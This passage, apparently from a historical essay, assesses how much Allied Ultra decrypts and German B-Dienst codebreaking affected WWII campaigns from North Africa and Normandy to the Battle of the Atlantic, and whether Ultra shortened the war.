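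Auchinleck said that without Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo", and Hinsley agrees. The case is strong but not conclusive, because the ground favoured the defenders and Rommel's troops were exhausted. He had also started into Egypt with only 44 tanks and had just lost his source in Cairo. But Ultra had helped to expose that source, so British codebreaking caused some of Rommel's lack of information in July.

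Erskine's figures for the number of days in each month on which GC&CS broke the German army keys show how incomplete the coverage still was:

| Key | July 1942 | October 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Chaffinch I (general) | 6 | 18 |
| Chaffinch II (to higher authorities) | 16 | 22 |
| Chaffinch III (administrative) | 13 | 21 |
| Phoenix (army to corps and divisions) | 7 | 27 |
| Total out of a possible 124 | 42 | 88 |

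GC&CS therefore broke about a third of the possible settings in July and 71% in October. *Bletchley Park vs Berlin* also reports longer delays than Hinsley's average of 24 hours, with only half of the breaks in this period coming within 48 hours and Phoenix usually several days late. These figures exclude the air force and liaison keys, which GC&CS was also reading.

Yet Ultra probably mattered more in July than in the autumn. When the British attacked at El Alamein on 23 October, they had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as the enemy, and Hinsley thinks this superiority counted for more than Ultra. His review of Bennett contrasts the "thin trickle" of intelligence that was crucial to Auchinleck's weaker army with the larger flow that made little difference to the outcome in the autumn. Intelligence seems to have mattered most when the two sides were close enough in strength for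 a better decision to change the result, though a commander still needed some force to act on it, as the British had found at Malta.

The stream of decrypts also continued throughout Rommel's retreat, but the Eighth Army failed to cut him off before he reached Tunisia.

### Alam Halfa and the argument over supplies

Between these two battles Rommel tried once more to break through, at Alam Halfa. On 17 August GC&CS sent Cairo a decrypt that outlined his intentions, and Ultra gave the approximate date. He attacked on the night of 30 August, and General Bernard Montgomery, the new commander of the Eighth Army, was ready for him. Hinsley does not think the British defeated Rommel in the field even then. Rommel gave up on 2 September because he was short of fuel. Malta had received new supplies, and British forces, again guided by decrypts, had destroyed 33% of his cargo and 41% of his fuel at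 sea in the second half of August.

They kept attacking his supplies after the battle. When a decrypt showed that a convoy would leave Italy on 6 September, Churchill told the heads of the navy and air force that this was an occasion for a "supreme effort". The International Churchill Society (2013) records that the attack sank three of the four merchant ships, which were carrying aviation fuel. In October the British sank 45% of the cargo that sailed.

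Some historians give Ultra less credit. O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013), in *The Other Ultra*, studied the attacks on shipping in the two months before Alam Halfa and concluded that Ultra was "not always accurate or timely" (quoted in *New article on ULTRA in the Med*, 2013). Martin van Creveld, a historian of military supply, argues that Rommel's main difficulty was moving supplies from the ports to the front. Tobruk could handle only a fifth of what the Axis forces at El Alamein needed, and trucks had to bring the rest 800 miles from Benghazi or 1,400 miles from Tripoli.

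Van Creveld argues that Rommel would have been short of fuel even if every ship had arrived, which weakens the claim that sinkings alone caused the shortage. But it also means that Rommel had no reserve to make up for losses at sea, so the sinkings probably had a real effect at Alam Halfa.

### Tunisia and Anzio

Ultra played no part in preparing the Allied landings in north-west Africa in November 1942, and the planners badly underestimated how many troops Germany might send to Tunisia. The Germans introduced new army keys for the campaign. GC&CS soon broke the key used between the army and Rome, but read it with considerable delay. It did not read the key used within Tunisia until February 1943, and then only irregularly. So GC&CS had trouble with new keys even after the Allies had learned to use Ultra well.

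In March Montgomery received Rommel's plan for an attack at Medenine the evening before it began, at about the same time as Rommel's superior, Field Marshal Kesselring, did. Deutsch gives this as a striking example of Rommel's bad luck with Ultra. Hinsley gives the decrypt less weight, because patrols and air reconnaissance were already giving the British enough information.

One decrypt probably prevented a disaster at Anzio, on the Italian coast south of Rome, where the Allies landed on 22 January 1944. On 30 January the American commander, General John Lucas, attacked inland and lost about 5,500 men in three days. Only six of the 767 American Rangers who tried to slip into the town of Cisterna returned. General Harold Alexander, who commanded the Allied armies in Italy, ordered another attack for 4 February.

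*Influence of Ultra Intelligence Upon General Clark at Anzio* (Fournier, 1983) describes how a decrypt reached the headquarters of General Mark Clark, Lucas's superior, on 3 February. It contained Kesselring's plan for a counterattack, including the units he would use and their objectives. Clark cancelled the new attack and told Lucas to dig in. The order reached Lucas around midnight, a few hours before his troops were due to advance into a large German force. Lucas had no access to Ultra, but he guessed in his diary that Clark had received "conclusive information" from a source he could not ignore.

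The Germans attacked on 4 February. They captured the town of Aprilia and pushed back a British division, but Allied artillery and aircraft stopped them before they reached the sea. Fournier believes the Germans would have destroyed the beachhead if they had caught Lucas's troops in the middle of their own attack. Hinsley also credits Ultra with saving the beachhead that month.

Clark could act on the warning immediately because he already had the forces he needed to dig in. He was also lucky that it came in time. Kesselring had planned the counterattack for 28 January, six days before the decrypt arrived, but had postponed it because Allied bombing had disrupted his supplies.

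Winterbotham accused Clark of ignoring Ultra and missing a chance to take Rome just after the Anzio landing. Fournier rejects this, because the decrypts showed strong German forces moving towards Anzio and gave Clark good reason to be cautious. But Fournier thinks Clark could have pressed Lucas to take a larger beachhead.

### Normandy

The planners of the Normandy landings had command of the sea and the air, but they also needed to know that Germany could not quickly concentrate strong armoured divisions against the beaches. In mid-1943 they worked out how many German troops the invasion could face and still succeed.

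The Allies could not learn from Ultra whether the Germans would exceed this limit, because German forces in France were still using land lines. In January 1944 the Allies doubled the length of the invasion front and enlarged the assault force, relying on evidence from agents, the resistance, captured documents and photographs. Ultra intelligence about the west became plentiful only in the following months, through Japanese reports sent from Berlin, new army and air force keys, and the Tunny link to Field Marshal von Rundstedt.

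In the second half of May, decrypts showed that the Germans were reinforcing Normandy and the Cherbourg peninsula. The Allies still had time to change their plans for the landings on and behind Utah beach, the westernmost one. They also had an accurate picture of nearly all the German divisions in the west, with two important exceptions:

- Ultra showed that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the area of Caen in mid-May, but neither Ultra nor any other source gave its exact position. Hinsley considers this the decisive reason why the Allies failed to take Caen on the first or second day.
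- The 352nd Infantry Division, a good and partly mobile unit, was on the coast without the Allies' knowledge. It delayed their advance from Omaha and Gold beaches.

He argues that the trouble these two divisions caused gives some idea of what the landings would have been like without Ultra. This is reasonable, though the Allies would still have known something about the other divisions from agents and photographs.

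Ultra provided nothing about the German army for the first 48 hours after the landings on 6 June. GC&CS could temporarily no longer read the link to Rundstedt, and it did not read the army's new Enigma keys regularly until 17 June. By then the Allies had secured their bridgehead.

Air force keys partly filled the gap, because liaison officers with the army and parachute units used them. On the morning of 10 June, decrypts revealed the location of the headquarters of Panzer Group West, which was to direct the main armoured counterattack. Allied aircraft destroyed the headquarters later that day. On 12 June, decrypts warned of a counterattack near Carentan and helped the US First Army repel it.

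Unlike British forces in 1940, the Allies could now bomb a headquarters within hours of learning where it was. They had a secure way to deliver the information, staff who understood it and control of the air. But breaking unfamiliar keys still took much longer than using the decrypts, and GC&CS could not read the new army keys regularly until eleven days after the landings.

### Arnhem and the Ardennes

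After the breakout from Normandy in August 1944, the Allies had more Ultra than ever and far stronger forces than Germany. But Hinsley thinks they suffered two setbacks that they might have avoided by considering Ultra more carefully.

In September 1944 the Allies dropped airborne troops in the Netherlands to seize a series of bridges, but the troops could not hold the last one, over the Rhine at Arnhem. Two German armoured divisions were in the area, both badly weakened, but the CIA's *The Battle of Arnhem* explains that the Germans could build other, less experienced units around them. Most of the tanks the Allies faced arrived from Germany after the operation had begun, so an accurate count beforehand would have made the danger look smaller than it was. The planners needed to ask how fast the Germans could reinforce. They also ignored advice from the Dutch, who knew the country.

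The other was the German offensive in the Ardennes that December. Allied intelligence staff had already given little weight to a report from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin and to the sudden drop in German radio traffic. According to HistoryNet, Ultra also showed that the Germans were moving ammunition and fuel into the region behind the Ardennes. Germany was desperately short of both and had no reason to expect a major Allied attack there, so it was probably preparing one of its own. But senior headquarters believed the war was almost over and Germany could no longer mount an offensive.

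## What codebreaking changed in the Atlantic, measured on both sides

The war against the U-boats left better figures than any land campaign. Convoys sailed every few days on known routes, both navies recorded sightings and sinkings, and after the war the Allies held the files of both codebreaking services. But while GC&CS was reading the U-boats' messages, Germany's B-Dienst was often reading messages about the convoys, so a change in losses could come from either side's success.

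### Evasive routing in 1941

From June 1941 the Admiralty used naval Enigma mainly to send convoys around the U-boats. The U-boat command radioed its boats to form a line across a convoy's likely route. Suppose ten boats wait 15 miles apart, in a line 135 miles long, and a convoy is heading for the middle. The convoy has to shift its track by about 70 miles to clear the end of the line, and perhaps 10 more to stay out of sight. At 8 knots, a 30-degree turn takes it 96 miles sideways in a day, so it gets clear in about 20 hours. A two-day-old decrypt is therefore still useful if the convoy was three days from the line when the Germans sent the order. Once a U-boat had sighted the convoy, turning rarely helped, because a U-boat on the surface was faster than a merchant ship.

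Russell puts the delay in reading naval Enigma at about 48 hours for the rest of 1941, which was often short enough. According to Hinsley, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June. The average fell to 120,000 tons from July to December, with 62,000 tons sunk in November. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats.

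That figure depends on what would have happened without Ultra. If losses had stayed at 282,000 tons a month, the saving over six months would be 970,000 tons. A saving of 1.5 million tons would require losses to have risen by 31%, to 370,000 tons a month. *Start of Wolf Packs*, a chapter in a history of anti-submarine warfare, gives an average of about 18 U-boats at sea in the Atlantic in April 1941 and 36 in August. If losses had doubled along with the number of U-boats, the saving would be 2.7 million tons, which makes Hinsley's figure look cautious, although the new boats probably sank less than the old ones because Germany was short of experienced commanders.

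All these figures attribute the whole fall in losses to Ultra, but other things also changed in 1941. The escorts had improved, and they did so well in March that the U-boats gave up close-range surface attacks in April. The Allies also began escorting convoys all the way across the ocean that year. Escorting convoys the whole way is the hardest of the other causes to separate from Ultra, because it took effect in the same months.

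Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean in the second half of the year. If all of them had left on 1 July and this had cut losses by a third, losses would have fallen from 370,000 tons a month to about 250,000. The actual average was less than half that. The temporary withdrawal of U-boats from the North Atlantic in November does not explain much either, since losses in the other five months still averaged only 132,000 tons. The US Navy started escorting Atlantic convoys only in September, too late to explain a fall that began in July.

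Hinsley attributes this first defeat of the U-boats entirely to Ultra. The timing supports a large effect, though he counts June among the bad months, when GC&CS was already reading the traffic. Ultra probably saved around a million tons of shipping. Any saving beyond that depends on how many ships the extra U-boats would have sunk, which nobody can observe.

### The loss of access in 1942

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted a four-rotor Enigma, and GC&CS could not read their messages until mid-December. Shipping losses in those months were very heavy, and would show what Ultra had been worth if nothing else had changed. *The Battle of the Atlantic* (Keegan, 2007) gives 129 ships sunk in June, 136 in July and 117 in August.

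But the rise began in January, while GC&CS could still read the old key. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Germany sent its U-boats to the American east coast, where merchant ships sailed alone with few escorts and almost no air cover. Ultra could not have been used to route convoys around the U-boats there, because at first there were no convoys. In March the U-boats sank about half a million tons, much of it off that coast. Germany also had more U-boats every month. Throughout the year, B-Dienst read Naval Cypher No. 3, which the Allies used for messages about Atlantic convoys. By December it could read 80% of them.

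The months before and after GC&CS regained access are a better test, because by then the U-boats had returned to the convoy routes. GC&CS recovered the key on 13 December 1942, and in the first two weeks of January the U-boats found only one convoy on the main North Atlantic routes. On 15 January Admiral Dönitz wrote in his war diary that four convoys had slipped past him since the end of December. He assumed that the enemy had finally abandoned the routes it had used for nearly six months, which he had found inexplicable.

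Even in this comparison, the fall in sightings does not measure the effect of Ultra alone. According to Keegan, the British added precautions to their cipher on 15 December, and B-Dienst could not read it again until February. The Germans therefore lost this source on the convoys in the same week that the Allies began reading U-boat signals again. Winter storms also hid convoys from the U-boats. Ultra very probably still helped, since the Allies could not have steered convoys around the patrol lines so well without knowing where the lines were.

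### What B-Dienst gained

During the war, American scientists calculated from naval records how much sea a U-boat could search in a day, without knowing that B-Dienst had been telling the U-boats where to look. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (Report 68), a top-secret US Navy study, corrected the calculation in the early 1950s. The analysts had B-Dienst's weekly reports, Dönitz's war diary and the American files of decrypted U-boat messages.

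The study covers 266 convoys that crossed between North America and Britain from July 1942 to March 1944. It excludes June to mid-September 1943, when the U-boats were not operating against these convoys. A convoy counts as "compromised" if B-Dienst decrypted useful information about it within about a week, whether or not Dönitz used it. A convoy found by any U-boat counts as one contact, however many other boats joined in.

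| Period | Compromised convoys that U-boats contacted | Other convoys that U-boats contacted | Ships lost from compromised convoys | Ships lost from other convoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1942 | 16 of 37 (43%) | 21 of 63 (33%) | 58 | 65 |
| January–May 1943 | 30 of 57 (53%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 100 | 26 |
| September 1943–March 1944 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 14 of 83 (17%) | 4 | 10 |
| All | 48 of 98 (49%) | 43 of 168 (26%) | 162 | 101 |

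Chance would almost never produce a gap as wide as 49% against 26%. But half of the uncompromised convoys sailed in the last period, when the U-boats were doing badly for many reasons. The gap is narrower within each period, which is the fairer comparison. If compromise had made no difference within a period, the U-boats would have contacted about 42 of the compromised convoys on average, but they contacted 48. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

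The Operations Evaluation Group also allowed for the number of U-boats and convoys at sea. It reasoned that contacts should rise in proportion to both, and that the remaining factor is the area a boat effectively searches in a day:

search rate = (contacts × area of ocean) / (average number of convoys at sea × U-boat days)

For the uncompromised convoys of July to December 1942, this gives 21 × 3,000,000 / (4.54 × 5,675), or about 2,450 square miles a day. A boat moving at 10 knots and seeing everything in a strip 10 miles wide would cover about the same area. Over all three periods, the rate was 1,750 square miles a day for uncompromised convoys and 2,850 for compromised ones. The rate was higher for compromised convoys because U-boats searched the right part of the sea when B-Dienst had read about a convoy, not because they actually searched more of it.

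Dönitz could find convoys without fresh decrypts, which kept the effect from being larger. He knew from earlier decrypts how often convoys sailed and roughly which way they went. He could usually predict a convoy's position to within a day's run along its route and 500 to 600 miles to either side. In fair weather, ten boats could search that area in about two days.

Dönitz also had more intelligence than he could use. He believed in attacking one convoy with as many boats as possible, and early in May 1943 he had 40 chasing the convoy ONS 5, which left hardly any for the others. According to the war diary, he chose 28 of the compromised convoys as targets. His boats found 22 of these and sank 89 of their ships, a third of all the losses in the study. In March 1943, for instance, B-Dienst read an order diverting the convoy HX 229. Dönitz cancelled instructions that were only a few hours old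 and sent his boats after the convoy. They sank 22 ships from HX 229 and a nearby convoy, SC 122.

### How many ships the broken cipher cost

The Operations Evaluation Group concluded that the U-boats would probably have sunk about 100 fewer ships without B-Dienst's decrypts. It did not explain how it got this number, but a comparison of convoy losses gives nearly the same one. The uncompromised convoys lost an average of 0.6 ships each. At that rate, the 98 compromised convoys would have lost 59 ships, but they lost 162, or 103 more.

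This calculation has the same weakness as the overall contact figures. Comparing each compromised convoy only with uncompromised convoys from the same period reduces the excess to about 56 ships. That result is also fragile, because it relies on only 22 uncompromised convoys in early 1943, and one of them, ON 166, lost 15 ships. Without ON 166, the excess would be about 93.

A companion study reached a similar range by another route. Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, used only Dönitz's war diary, which mentions decrypts in connection with 39 of the 266 convoys. U-boats contacted 59% of those and 30% of the rest. Behrens then asked how many convoys the U-boats would have found at the lower search rate, which he put at 1,900 square miles a day:

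1,900 × 6.6 convoys × 18,666 U-boat days / 3,000,000 square miles = 78 contacts

U-boats actually made 91 contacts with convoys. They sank an average of 2.56 ships per contact when the diary did not link the contact to decrypts, so at that rate they would have sunk about 199 ships in 78 contacts. They actually sank 263, or 64 more. A little over half of the difference comes from the extra contacts, and the rest from heavier losses per contact, presumably because Dönitz had time to gather more boats.

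Behrens thought the true number might well be 100, because B-Dienst had also compromised many convoys that the diary does not mention. But Dönitz's staff may have been more likely to record a decrypt when it led them to a convoy, which would make decrypts look more useful than they were. Behrens also wrote Report 68, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently. Neither accounts for how much B-Dienst's general knowledge of routes and timetables helped the Germans find the uncompromised convoys. A fair estimate seems to be 60 to 100 ships, or 23% to 38% of the losses on these routes.

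### Why the Allied gain is harder to measure

The Operations Evaluation Group could compare convoys that B-Dienst had read about with convoys it had not. The analysts could not make the same comparison for Allied codebreaking, because a single decrypted order to a group of U-boats could affect every convoy in the area. They tried three other approaches.

A first comparison showed no relationship between the number of German orders decrypted promptly each month and the U-boats' search rate. Dönitz sent more orders when his boats were failing to find convoys, so the count depended on how the battle was going as well as on the codebreakers.

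They then looked at individual groups of U-boats from March 1943 to March 1944. Groups made 16 contacts with convoys in the 20 cases where the Allies had timely decrypts about them, and 15 in the 17 cases where the Allies had none in time. The difference is small, but counting contacts misses diversions that worked in other ways. A diverted convoy might keep a large pack searching empty sea while other convoys went past, or the pack might find it so late that Dönitz soon called off the chase.

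The third approach was to look for convoys that escaped because of a diversion. Between December 1942 and May 1943 the Allies diverted every convoy on these routes except one, and most of them several times. The records clearly attribute about a fifth of the diversions to nearby U-boats, and for perhaps half that is a reasonable guess. But the analysts could not trace any diversion to a decrypt rather than to direction-finding or air reconnaissance, probably partly because wartime security rules kept the source of intelligence out of ordinary papers.

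The best clue to codebreaking's effect is the U-boats' search rate against uncompromised convoys. In late 1942, when the Allies could not read U-boat messages until the final weeks, the rate was 2,450 square miles a day. It fell to 1,400 in early 1943, when the Allies read the messages with interruptions, and was 1,550 in the winter of 1943–44, when they read nearly all of them. The Operations Evaluation Group attributed much of this drop to Allied decrypts.

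Some of the drop had other causes. In early 1943 Dönitz sent his boats after compromised convoys, so they had less time to look for the rest. By the following winter he had little intelligence to distract them, but Allied aircraft forced the boats to spend much of the day under water, where they could see very little. The figures for late 1942 and the last winter are based on only 21 and 14 contacts, and chance would produce a difference that large nearly one time in five.

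The speed of decryption also varied widely. In March 1943 Op-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking section, decrypted only 12% of the U-boat messages in its files within a day, and half within three days. From mid-September 1943 to March 1944 it decrypted 74% within a day.

### What else decided May 1943

In May 1943 Dönitz withdrew his boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes. The exchange of ships for U-boats there had turned against him very suddenly:

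| 1943 | Merchant ships sunk | U-boats sunk | Ships per U-boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

The Germans lost the battle even though their codebreakers at B-Dienst had good intelligence on 14 of the 15 convoys in March and 17 of the 20 in May, their two best months in the study. A failure to read the convoy cipher therefore cannot explain the loss.

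The Allies also did not win it by avoiding the U-boats. By March Dönitz had about 120 boats at sea in the Atlantic, and a convoy that turned away from one group was likely to meet another. Hinsley thinks the size of the fleet had made evasive routing impossible. Smith's *Hell's Highway* describes the battle for convoys SC 122 and HX 229, in which 44 U-boats attacked in the "air gap" off Greenland, a stretch of ocean that land-based aircraft could not reach.

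From the end of March the Allies fought the U-boats around the convoys instead. They closed the air gap with long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers, and added groups of warships to reinforce threatened convoys. Better radar found U-boats on the surface, and new direction-finders on the escorts located them when they used their radios. Land-based aircraft sank 30 of the 60 U-boats in the table, surface ships sank 27 and carrier aircraft sank three. Hinsley regards Ultra as one of several factors, but an important one because it helped the Allies put scarce ships and aircraft where they would meet U-boats.

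The Allies replaced Naval Cypher No. 3 in June 1943, after Dönitz had already withdrawn his boats, so the change did not cause his defeat, but it made recovery harder. When his boats returned in September, B-Dienst could read little except the routes given to stragglers and some early meeting points, and in December the Allies disguised those too. By March 1944, B-Dienst had obtained good intelligence on only four of 87 convoys. Dönitz tried to use what intelligence he had against 15 convoys. His boats found three and sank four ships.

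That winter, the U-boats' search rate was about a third lower than in late 1942, but the number of ships they sank per convoy contacted had fallen further, from 3.3 to 0.9. Escorts and aircraft were now preventing more losses after contact than the Allies could have prevented by hiding the convoys better. Decrypts also helped the escorts, for example by revealing German tactics and equipment, so some of the fall in sinkings per convoy was connected to codebreaking.

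Keegan argues that the Allies could have won the Battle of the Atlantic without codebreakers, although they helped to tip the balance. He cites the historian Clay Blair's count that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, less than 1%. Blair's count must be narrow, because the Operations Evaluation Group found 263 ships sunk from convoys on three routes in part of the war. It probably leaves out ships that had fallen behind or gone ahead of their convoys. More importantly, the ships that arrived safely include those that the Allies steered around U-boats using Ultra, so the low loss rate cannot show that Ultra was unnecessary. Keegan's argument is stronger for 1943, when the Allies had the means to sink U-boats, than for 1941, when they had few escorts and depended more on not being found.

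### The hunt for refuelling submarines

After Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the convoy routes, he needed his refuelling submarines more than ever. A standard U-boat could spend 16 to 20 days on patrol, and refuelling at sea raised this to as many as 36. On 24 May 1943 he ordered most of his North Atlantic boats to an area southwest of the Azores, beyond the reach of land-based aircraft, to attack convoys between the United States and Gibraltar. The Allies read the order the next day. They diverted the convoys, and none of them met a U-boat in June. They also sent warship groups centred on small aircraft carriers to hunt the U-boats.

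Between 1 June and 15 September, Allied forces made 44 attacks in this area, sank 15 U-boats and damaged nine. How much decrypts helped varied from one attack to the next, as three of the refuelling submarines show:

| Refueller | Sunk | What decrypts had revealed |
|---|---|---|
| U-118 | 12 June | An order read on 11 June gave its position for 8 and 9 June |
| U-487 | 13 July | The latest position was 18 days old, but earlier messages had shown the usual refuelling area |
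| U-117 | 7 August | Orders read on 1 August told it where to meet a U-boat that was on its way home |

Direction-finding also helped the Allies find U-118. Aircraft had damaged another submarine, U-758, and the refuellers that went to help it had trouble finding it and kept using their radios. Russell notes that the Allies read these later messages only on 13 June, the day after U-118 sank. U-117 had missed its first meeting, and the Allies did not read the message giving the new meeting place until 14 August, a week too late. But they already knew the general area, and an aircraft found both boats together.

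The Operations Evaluation Group tried to measure how much the decrypts helped in this hunt. It assumed that a U-boat was easier to find for about five days after a date for which a message gave its position. If the Allies decrypted the message on the second day, the group counted the boat as exposed for the rest of the five days.

| | Exposed U-boats | Other U-boats |
|---|---|---|
| Days that U-boats spent in the area | 246 | 1,673 |
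| Attacks | 9 (3.7% per day) | 35 (2.1% per day) |
| Sinkings | 5 (2.0% per day) | 10 (0.6% per day) |

The numbers are small, so chance could explain some of the difference. The exposed boats account for 12.8% of the days. If exposure had made no difference, their expected share would have been 5.6 of the 44 attacks and 1.9 of the 15 sinkings. Chance alone would give them nine or more attacks about 10% of the time, and five or more sinkings about 3% of the time. The evidence that exposure mattered is therefore weak for attacks and fairly good for sinkings.

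The 3% would fall below 1% if U-117, which aircraft sank one day after its exposed period ended, had counted as exposed. The analysts could connect only about 35 of the 44 attacks to particular boats and counted the rest as unexposed, which may hide part of the effect. On the other hand, the calculation treats the attacks as independent, although carrier aircraft often found several boats together or attacked the same boat repeatedly. That makes a chance result more likely than these percentages suggest.

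The comparison also leaves out what the Allies had learned earlier. In mid-July nearly all their decrypts were at least two weeks late, yet the carrier groups sank seven U-boats in four hunts that month. The Allies knew from older messages how the Germans arranged refuelling and which boats carried the fuel. When direction-finders picked up a burst of radio traffic from a small area of empty ocean, the staff could guess that U-boats were meeting there.

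Germany commissioned 18 refuelling submarines, and the Allies sank 16 of them. Six were lost on the way to or from their stations and ten on station. Two of those ten went down in 1942, before the Allies could read the U-boats' new key. For five of the ten, the decrypts were recent and precise enough to lead the attackers to the boat. The loss of U-487 upset a plan to send 11 submarines to the Far East, because it was supposed to refuel them. By the end of August, the Allies had sunk five of the 11, and one had turned back. Dönitz then had only 40 operational U-boats at sea, and most were going home early or starting patrols that were cut short for lack of fuel.

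## Whether codebreaking shortened the war

The defeat of the U-boats in 1943 let the Allies ship an army to Britain and land it in Normandy in June 1944. Germany surrendered eleven months later. Hinsley thought this would have taken years longer without Ultra. According to MyJoyOnline, John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, the successor to GC&CS, puts the difference at several months and calls anything more "just unrealistic".

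### Hinsley's estimates

Historians can establish from the files what a decrypt said, when it reached a commander, what else he knew and what he then ordered. Hinsley separated these questions from that of how the rest of the war would have gone without the decrypt, which the files cannot show. He called such counterfactual history "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one", and tried to limit the guesswork by staying close to what Ultra had demonstrably done. He thought it was reasonable to imagine a war without Ultra because GC&CS had come close to failing.

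He rejected the claim that Ultra won the war because he believed the Allies would have won without it once the United States joined in December 1941, though later and with greater losses. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none, as far as he knew.

Hinsley's estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war varied. His 1992 lecture said that without Ultra the Normandy landing would have been delayed until 1946, but gave no total for the war. In October 1993 he told computer security researchers at Cambridge that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four. By the end of that talk, his estimate was two years, perhaps three, possibly four. The British Academy's memoir of him, *Extract relating to military intelligence work*, records a lower estimate of certainly one year and perhaps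 two.

The journal Cryptologia later printed the 1993 talk. According to a letter to its editor, included in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, Hinsley had been addressing non-specialists and did not know about the publication, although he had corrected the transcript. Later accounts have also exaggerated the estimate. The BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* cites the official history for the view that the outcome would have been uncertain without Bletchley Park, but in both talks Hinsley said that the Allies would have won without it.

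### The argument in steps

| Step | What happens without Ultra | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rommel takes Egypt in the summer of 1942 | Records of the decrypts Auchinleck received, and his own verdict; the fall of Egypt is an inference |
| 2 | Malta falls too, and the Allies clear North Africa in the summer of 1944 at the earliest, instead of May 1943 | Conjecture |
| 3 | The Allies may abandon the Mediterranean and prepare to cross the Channel directly, but U-boats sink many more of their ships | Records of actual sinkings; the extra sinkings are an estimate |
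| 4 | The Allies eventually build enough ships and sink enough U-boats, but can land in France only in 1946 | Conjecture |
| 5 | They face stronger defences and know less about them | Records of what Ultra revealed about German divisions and new weapons; the effect on a later landing is conjecture |
| 6 | The advance into Germany takes longer than eleven months, and the war ends two to four years late | Conjecture |

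Egypt and the Atlantic are separate causes of delay, so the argument could still hold if one of them were rejected. For Egypt, Hinsley had some evidence of what the Axis expected. In early July 1942, decrypts showed that Rommel's army had asked for maps of the main Egyptian cities and that the Italian navy was preparing to escort troop convoys there. This proves that the Axis authorities were confident of taking Egypt, but they might have been wrong.

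Hinsley considered the objection that the Allies could have taken ships from the Pacific and landed in the spring of 1945. He replied that by then Germany would have finished its coastal defences and would have been bombarding Britain with V-weapons (flying bombs and rockets) and bringing new types of U-boat and jet aircraft into service. He added that unless the Allies had spent time on landings elsewhere, Germany would not have needed to keep large forces in the Mediterranean or Norway.

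A landing without Ultra would also have been harder to disguise. In an operation known as Double Cross, British intelligence controlled Germany's spies in Britain and used them to send false reports. Decrypts showed whether the Germans believed these reports. The Germans kept an army near Calais to meet a second landing that never came, partly because they believed the reports. Deutsch argues in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* that the Allies would have had to call off the Normandy landing if the Germans had seen through the deception.

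Hinsley went too far when he said in 1993 that Britain caught every arriving spy because it read the Enigma messages of the Abwehr, German military intelligence. According to the letter to Cryptologia, the Abwehr began sending agents in September 1940, but GC&CS did not issue its first decrypt from Abwehr Enigma until 25 December 1941. Britain must have caught the early arrivals by other means.

### Egypt and the shipping

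Deutsch agreed with Hinsley that Ultra mattered a great deal, and called victory in the spring of 1945 "unthinkable" without it. But he did not think it had saved Egypt, because Rommel's resources were so overstretched that he would hardly have reached the Nile delta or Suez in any case. Deutsch was mainly discussing the battles after Montgomery took command, when the British were much stronger, so his judgment is less convincing for July 1942. If it does hold for July, the Mediterranean would have reopened on time without Ultra, and any delay in ending the war would have had to come from the U-boats.

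David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, estimated the delay for a narrower case, in which the Allies never broke the U-boats' four-rotor key. According to HistoryNet, he used shipping figures to estimate that the Mediterranean offensives would have started three months late, the Allies would have had to move ships from the Pacific, and the Normandy landing would have been delayed until 1945. Copeland similarly suggests a delay of about a year or longer if Turing's group had not weakened the U-boats.

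A rough calculation shows why it is hard to explain a delay until 1946 by shipping losses alone. Suppose that by 1943 the Allies were building a round million tons of merchant ships a month more than they were losing. Losing the 1.5 million tons that Ultra is supposed to have saved in 1941 would then set the fleet back six weeks. A two-year delay would require about 24 million tons of extra losses. According to HistoryNet, losses were 5.6 million tons from February to November 1942, when GC&CS could not read the four-rotor key. At that rate, sinking 24 million tons would take more than three and a half years.

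The calculation is crude because it leaves out the two years of voyages that a ship lost in 1941 would have missed, when Britain had few ships to spare. Shortages in Britain could also have delayed the invasion in ways that tonnage does not measure. Even so, Kahn's date of 1945 seems easier to defend than Hinsley's 1946.

### The Eastern Front

In his last step, Hinsley assumes that the war in Europe could end only after the western Allies had landed in France and advanced into Germany. But most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union, and the Red Army would have kept fighting even if the landing had been late. Hinsley asked whether the Soviets would have defeated Germany, or Germany the Soviets, or neither, and said that not even counterfactual historians could answer. Without an answer, an estimate of when the war would have ended has a large gap. Deutsch conceded that Russians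 would have some reason to resent the question of whether the war could have been won without Ultra, and he limited his own claims to the West's share of the victory.

Ultra could also have affected the Eastern Front directly, because Britain sent Moscow disguised reports such as the one about Kursk. Hinsley said Britain began sending these reports a week after the German invasion and pretended they came from senior German officers by way of Switzerland. But Soviet commanders also had good air reconnaissance and a large network of spies behind the German lines, and Britain could intercept hardly any German signals around Leningrad. Deutsch doubted that the help did much good, since Stalin had dismissed warnings of the 1941 invasion.

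The indirect effects might have been larger. HistoryNet notes that more U-boats would have made it much harder to ship American supplies to the Soviet Union. Deutsch also wondered whether Stalin might have made a separate peace if the Germans had still held France. The Red Army might still have ended the war well before Hinsley's date, but it might not have advanced as fast as it did.

### The atomic bomb

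The United States dropped its first atomic bomb on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. The historian Jeffrey Richelson therefore suggested that Ultra may have shortened the war by only three months, the time until the Americans could have dropped an atomic bomb on Berlin or Hamburg. He thought Ultra might have shortened the war by up to two years if the bomb project had failed.

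Kahn also considered the atomic bomb when he imagined a war without Ultra. According to Uchronia's *Enigma Uncracked*, a summary of his essay, Rommel would have taken Cairo, U-boats would probably have prevented the build-up of troops in Britain, and the Allies would eventually have needed nuclear weapons to defeat Germany.

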